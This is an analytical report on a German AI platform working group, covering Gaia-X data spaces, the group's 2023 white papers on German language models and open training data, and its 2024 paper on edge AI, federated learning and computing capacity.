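Data spaces are meant to make such pooling possible. They consist of common rules and software through which organisations exchange data while each decides who may use its data and on what terms. Several machine makers could then learn from one another's failures without giving a competitor free access to their records. In 2020 the European Commission was planning such spaces, and Gaia-X, a project backed by the German government, companies and researchers, was supposed to provide a secure and competitive data infrastructure for Europe. Keim and Sattler thought data management technology would play a central role in both, and wanted more money for research on it.

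Gaia-X has since become much less ambitious. In November 2026, El Español reported in *Gaia-X relega su gran promesa de interconectar los espacios de datos* that it had already given up the idea of a large federated cloud, which would have joined many providers into one system, in favour of common rules for exchanging data. According to the newspaper, Gaia-X was now also giving less priority to connecting the data spaces, one of its founding aims. European recovery money was running out, and under a new chief executive the association planned to spend 2027 bringing its technology into regular use and applying it to AI agents.

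Some of the criticism comes from within Gaia-X. In October Ulrich Ahle, then its chief executive, argued in the El Español interview *Ulrich Ahle (Gaia-X)* (2026) that data spaces must survive once public money ends, and that Europe could no longer be content with funding pilot projects. In July Gaia-X and the International Data Spaces Association, which works on standards, were hoping that German industry would force a breakthrough, van der Beek (2026) reported in *Gaia-X en IDSA hopen op Duitse doorbraak dataspaces*. The acatech Foundation had just agreed to work with both to put data spaces into practice, according to the press release *Bringing data spaces into practice* (2026) in Daily Squib.

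Defenders say the need for data spaces has grown. The Austrian Institute of Technology argued in APA-OTS's *AIT treibt Aufbau zukunftsfähiger und souveräner Datenräume voran* (2026) that organisations must be able to share data across companies and borders without losing control of it. The institute coordinates Gaia-X's Austrian branch, so it has an interest in the project. Gaia-X promises "tangible economic value and market adoption" in what it calls "Season 2.0". Leadersnet's *Gaia-X-Gipfel lockte 400 Teilnehmer aus über 30 Ländern nach Wien* (2026) reported that Gaia-X's Vienna summit in November attracted 400 people from more than 30 countries, and that Austrian teams showed projects in tourism, health and public administration. This is evidence of interest, but Ahle's own test, whether companies continue to use data spaces without subsidies, is a better measure of success.

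The European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to strengthen Europe's own cloud capacity. The Gaia-X association welcomed the proposal in *Gaia-X Welcomes the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Daily Squib, 2026).

Gaia-X's difficulties suggest that the project needed more than research on data management, but they do not refute Keim and Sattler, who never predicted that it would succeed. After six years of work on architecture and standards, Gaia-X is still trying to turn that work into a business. Better tools could make it cheaper for the machine maker to join a data space, but its managers would still want to know what they gain by sharing their failure records with competitors.

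## The 2023 and 2024 white papers on language models, edge AI and computing power

The working group published two white papers on large language models in 2023. In 2024 it published one on edge AI, written jointly with the platform's group for security, law and ethics. All three appeared after Morik handed over the leadership in September 2022, but they are better evidence of her views than the papers from her time as head, because she is a named author of two of them.

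*Große Sprachmodelle* (Löser and Tresp, May 2023) lists Morik as one of four authors from the group, alongside Johannes Hoffart of SAP. Its sequel, *Große Sprachmodelle entwickeln und anwenden* (Löser and Tresp, December 2023), has the same team except for Morik, who is also not among the four experts interviewed for it. *Edge AI* (Ecker and Houdeau, July 2024) again names her as an author, together with four other members and two guests, one of whom, Sebastian Buschjäger, is from TU Dortmund. As before, the credits do not show who wrote which passage.

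### What a language model needs, and who builds them

The May 2023 paper lists four requirements for a large language model: good data, computing power, algorithms that use both efficiently, and people with the skills to train and run such models. Data and computing power had already been plentiful for some years when a suitable algorithm, the transformer, appeared in 2017.

A transformer turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers, so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. It then calculates how strongly the words in a passage relate to one another. In "the pump stopped because it had overheated", a trained model should link "it" to "pump". A transformer can process words in parallel, so it makes much better use of a large computer than older networks, which processed them one after another. During training, the software hides words in existing texts and adjusts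 the model until it predicts them better, using the hidden words as labels.

Löser and Tresp thought German research was in a fairly good position. Researchers from Germany had contributed to about 3% of the major models of 2022, which put the country sixth in Stanford University's AI Index. Their main concern was that large American and Chinese companies built most of the models and often gave outsiders little access. A German firm that wanted to use GPT-4 had to send its questions, perhaps containing program code or customers' data, to a supplier outside Europe, and could hardly check what the supplier had done about bias. The few German-only models used a design from 2018. BLOOM, a large open model trained in France, covered 46 languages and dialects, but not German.

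A paper on the website of the federal digital ministry, BMDS, later raised the same concern for public administration and warned of a lasting loss of Germany's ability to act. It also noted that dominant suppliers can lose much of their influence when the technology changes.

In the May paper, Löser and Tresp called for research on adapting existing models with little data, because a hospital or a machine maker rarely has enough text to train its own. One such method inserts small layers into a finished model and trains only those. They also wanted publicly usable German training data, closer European cooperation, and tests for performance, bias and energy use that could later support certification. Their technical goals were fewer invented answers, better logic, and links between language models and databases of facts.

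Morik probably wrote one passage on bias, which describes a Dortmund thesis by C. Wald; the reference entry for the thesis names Morik as editor. Wald adapted the same open model to texts from several online communities and compared what the versions wrote about different social groups. The version trained on WallStreetBets, a forum for share traders, was negative about every group, most of all bisexuals and Muslims. The method can reveal prejudice in texts before a company uses them for a chatbot.

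### Logic and mathematics

The May 2023 paper also states that language models lack ability in logical reasoning and mathematics because they represent logical connections only as similarities. Hinrich Schütze, a Munich language researcher whom Löser and Tresp interviewed, thought the field had reached a limit and did not see how anyone could fix the missing logic. Kersting, also quoted, thought larger models might surprise people with new abilities.

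Kersting turned out to be right. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

The 2023 statement described the models of the time reasonably well, but its explanation has not held up. Löser and Tresp wrote that only word sequences from the training data could play a role in what a model generates. The Olympiad's problems were new, so the models cannot have copied finished solutions from their training data. Training may start from similarity between words, but this evidently does not limit what a model can learn.

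A model that earns a gold-medal score may still make things up. A long proof can look convincing and still be wrong, so some mathematicians translate proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Löser and Tresp had asked for this kind of safeguard, listing ways to verify a model's conclusions.

### An open German data set

The December 2023 paper is about how companies and hospitals can use language models without depending on foreign suppliers. Its main recommendation is an open collection of German text that follows European rules and that companies may use commercially. German made up only 0.17% of the training text for Llama 2, Meta's widely used open model, or about 3.4 billion of two trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Löser and Tresp feared that models trained on so little German would make more mistakes in it.

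The size they propose is confusing. They say that a multilingual model may need only a few hundred billion German tokens, and equate this with 10 to 15 terabytes. But CulturaX, a web collection in their overview, has about 6.3 trillion tokens in 27 terabytes, or a little over four bytes per token. At that rate, 500 billion tokens fill about 2 terabytes, while 10 to 15 terabytes hold 2 to 3.5 trillion tokens. They may have meant text before cleaning. In acatech's press release *Generative AI* (2023), Löser asked for 20 terabytes, which he described as ten laptop hard disks.

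Copyright is a bigger obstacle to an open German data set than storage. CulturaX already contains 357 billion German tokens, but collections of this kind include copyrighted text, and their distributors rely on the American "fair use" rule. Licensing text instead is slow. The curators of the German Reference Corpus, a collection for linguists, had signed licence agreements with more than 200 rights holders by 2017, and the corpus had reached 55 billion words by 2023. Even so, only researchers may use it, and only for non-commercial purposes. An open data set would therefore need licence lawyers as well as data engineers, as Löser and Tresp recognise.

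They estimate that a complete project, from the data to a tested model, would cost 15 to 20 million euros. For a model at the level of ChatGPT 3.5, computing would account for only two to three million of this and take roughly three to four months on 1,000 GPUs. Most of the rest would pay for 20 to 30 highly qualified people. This request is much more specific than anything in the group's 2019 and 2020 papers, though the leading companies had already passed the level of ChatGPT 3.5.

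Two of the five authors worked for SAP. The company had invested in Aleph Alpha, one of the European start-ups that the paper presents as an alternative to American suppliers. The authors mention the investment themselves.

### Dividing the work between cloud and device

Edge AI also reduces dependence on foreign data centres, by moving some of the work out of them. That work can be training or inference. In training, a program adjusts a model's numbers to fit examples. In inference, the finished model processes new data, for instance to decide whether a noise comes from the left or the right.

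Training usually takes far more memory and computing power than running a trained model. Ecker and Houdeau give the example of a neural network that locates sounds. Developers can compress it to 16 kilobytes, but its training data may fill 160 megabytes, 10,000 times as much. An Arduino Uno, a small circuit board popular with hobbyists, has 32 kilobytes of program memory, which is enough for the network, but the training data would need 5,000 times that. A modern phone could easily store both.

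A nearby server, such as a computer in the factory hall, often sits between the cloud and the device. Engineers call this the fog. Ecker and Houdeau distinguish eight arrangements, based on a survey of AI for drones.

| Level | Training | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Cloud | Cloud |
| 1 | Cloud | Cloud and fog |
| 2 | Cloud | Fog |
| 3 | Cloud | Device |
| 4 | Cloud and fog | Cloud and fog |
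| 5 | Fog | Fog |
| 6 | Fog and device | Fog and device |
| 7 | Device | Device |

It makes sense to train the sound-locating network in the cloud and run it on the device. A health app that learns its owner's normal pulse might train and run its model on the phone, so that the readings never leave it.

Avoiding delay is the clearest reason to run AI on the device itself. A car that has to brake for an obstacle cannot wait for a distant server, and the time a message takes over a mobile network varies. If the car does the calculation itself, engineers can guarantee a maximum response time. An on-device system also keeps working when the connection fails, which matters for drones over a flooded valley.

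Edge AI's effect on energy use depends on the task. A pacemaker that stores and transmits only abnormal heartbeats saves battery power, though doctors cannot recover the discarded data if the filter misclassified abnormal heartbeats as normal. An electric car can save power by switching off its lane-change software at a red light. But a data centre can process many requests together on efficient chips, so moving the same large model to thousands of small devices might use more energy overall. Edge AI is most likely to save energy where the model is small or the device no longer has to send much data.

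Privacy and security can conflict. Local processing keeps sensitive data out of large central stores, and a successful attack on one device exposes less. But there are many more devices to attack, and an attacker who gets hold of one may be able to work out the model inside by measuring the device's power consumption or timing. Ecker and Houdeau therefore treat privacy as an advantage only as long as the devices are secure.

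Edge AI usually lowers model quality. A small device can run only a small model, and data from one machine contains little information about conditions elsewhere. A model trained on that data may also become outdated when a sensor ages or is replaced.

### Federated learning

Federated learning lets devices or companies learn from one another's data without exchanging it. In the usual version, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, a central server sends the current model to all participants. Each trains it on local data and returns only the updated parameters. The server averages these, giving more weight to participants with more data, and sends out the new model for the next round.

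Suppose three companies have 100, 300 and 600 examples, and after local training the same parameter in their models is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, respectively. The server calculates 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44 and sends the result back to all three.

Ecker and Houdeau define federated learning differently, as an approach in which local data and models do *not* adapt to one another through a central node. That describes decentralised variants such as swarm learning, where participants exchange updates directly. It does not fit their own example, in which warehouse robots learn from one another how to grip unfamiliar objects and a central point combines the numbers from the local models into a global model. The definition is probably a slip, and the example is the better guide.

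The raw data stay where they are in either case, which makes the method attractive to competitors who would hesitate to join a European data space. The method does not guarantee secrecy, because it can be possible to infer something about the raw data from the returned numbers.

### Resource-aware machine learning and Morik's research centre

The edge AI paper is the closest of the group's papers to Morik's own research. Her centre, SFB 876, studied resource-aware machine learning, which treats memory, energy, computing time and communication as limits from the start, instead of building the best possible model and then trying to shrink it. The centre brought together specialists in machine learning, embedded systems, communication networks and databases, who worked with physicists and medical researchers and tested their methods in transport, logistics and manufacturing.

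One way to reduce the memory a neural network needs is to restrict its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. An ordinary network typically stores each weight in 32 bits, but a binarised network allows only the values +1 and −1, so a single bit is enough. A network with a million weights then needs 125 kilobytes instead of four megabytes.

The restriction usually reduces accuracy somewhat. It helps mainly with inference, because developers normally keep more precise weights during training so that rounding does not erase most of the small adjustments.

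In a 2021 conference paper that Ecker and Houdeau cite, Buschjäger and colleagues combined this with another saving. Memory chips use less energy at a lower voltage, but then some bits flip by accident. For example, a neuron might add up values of +1 and −1 and respond if the sum is above zero. Each flipped weight changes the sum by two. If the sum is 10, the neuron still responds after four flips, but if it is 2, one flip can stop it from responding. A network trained to keep a larger margin therefore tolerates lower-voltage, less reliable memory.

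The edge AI paper lists 36 references, ten of which come from Morik, her Dortmund colleagues or books she co-edited. They include the three volumes that sum up SFB 876 and a 2016 article by Piatkowski, Lee and Morik on models that use only whole numbers, which suits processors too simple for decimal arithmetic. Another describes linked production lines where a model predicts at each station whether a part can still reach the required quality, so the factory can stop spending money on parts that can't.

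The recommendations also show Dortmund's influence. Ecker and Houdeau suggest the SFB 876 books to university teachers and name the centre first when they list German strengths in the field. They insist that neural networks are not the only option, and cite a book by Morik and Peter Marwedel for alternatives such as decision trees. Buschjäger may have contributed some of this, so the influence may not be Morik's alone.

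### Large computers or small models

Kersting and Tresp had already asked for shared computing clusters in 2019, and the December 2023 paper called for capacity to grow with demand. The best argument for this is that developers often make small models by compressing a large one or training a small one to imitate it, so someone has to build the large model first. Some abilities have also appeared only as models grew. Researchers without access to large machines cannot study those abilities properly, and some of the best will leave for companies that have such machines.

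Ecker and Houdeau argue for small models because German industry sells cars, machines and medical devices, which need fast and reliable answers more than the ability to write essays. The chips for these models do not have to come from the most advanced factories, so European firms have a better chance of making them than of catching up with Nvidia. Ecker and Houdeau both work for Infineon, which makes chips for such devices. Adoption is slow, they write, because each combination of hardware and software needs its own solution, program libraries quickly become outdated, and few accepted tests would convince a customer. They propose shared building blocks that each industry could adapt, and want publicly funded AI projects to treat low energy use as a secondary goal.

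Germany's public computing capacity has grown a lot since 2023, when the JUWELS computer in Jülich had 3,744 GPUs and Google had announced a machine with 26,000 of a newer type. Jülich's new supercomputer, JUPITER, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia processors. It is the largest public machine in Germany that AI researchers can use, though they share it with climate scientists and others. Smaller machines in Stuttgart and Garching and four AI service centres provide further capacity. A reliable national total is hard to give because official figures do not separate AI computing from the rest, as the OECD pointed out in 2023.

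The largest commercial data centres have grown much faster. JUPITER draws roughly 16 megawatts at full load. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is about 60 times as much. Power is only a rough measure of computing capacity, but no plausible increase in German research funding would close a gap this large.

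This weakens the case for shared computers only if the aim is to match the leading companies. JUPITER has 24 times as many processors as the German model of 2023 would have required, and they are newer. It is large enough to train mid-sized open models, test other people's models and develop compact versions for devices. Public money probably does the most good in this kind of work, since companies that make pumps or brakes have their own reasons to pay for turning the results into products.

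### The group's work in 2025 and 2026

In May 2026, the group's English web page listed no items dated 2026. The newest dated item was a June 2025 interview about explainable AI with Wojciech Samek, a group member from TU Berlin and the Heinrich Hertz Institute. The page is incomplete, and the platform keeps a fuller list in German.

Explainable AI methods show why a model gave a particular answer, for example by marking the parts of an X-ray image that led to a diagnosis. Both the May 2023 paper and the edge AI paper had named explainability as an unsolved problem. Ecker and Houdeau wanted explanations partly for repairs, because if a machine's model starts giving wrong warnings, an engineer needs to find out whether the fault lies in the model, the sensor or the machine.
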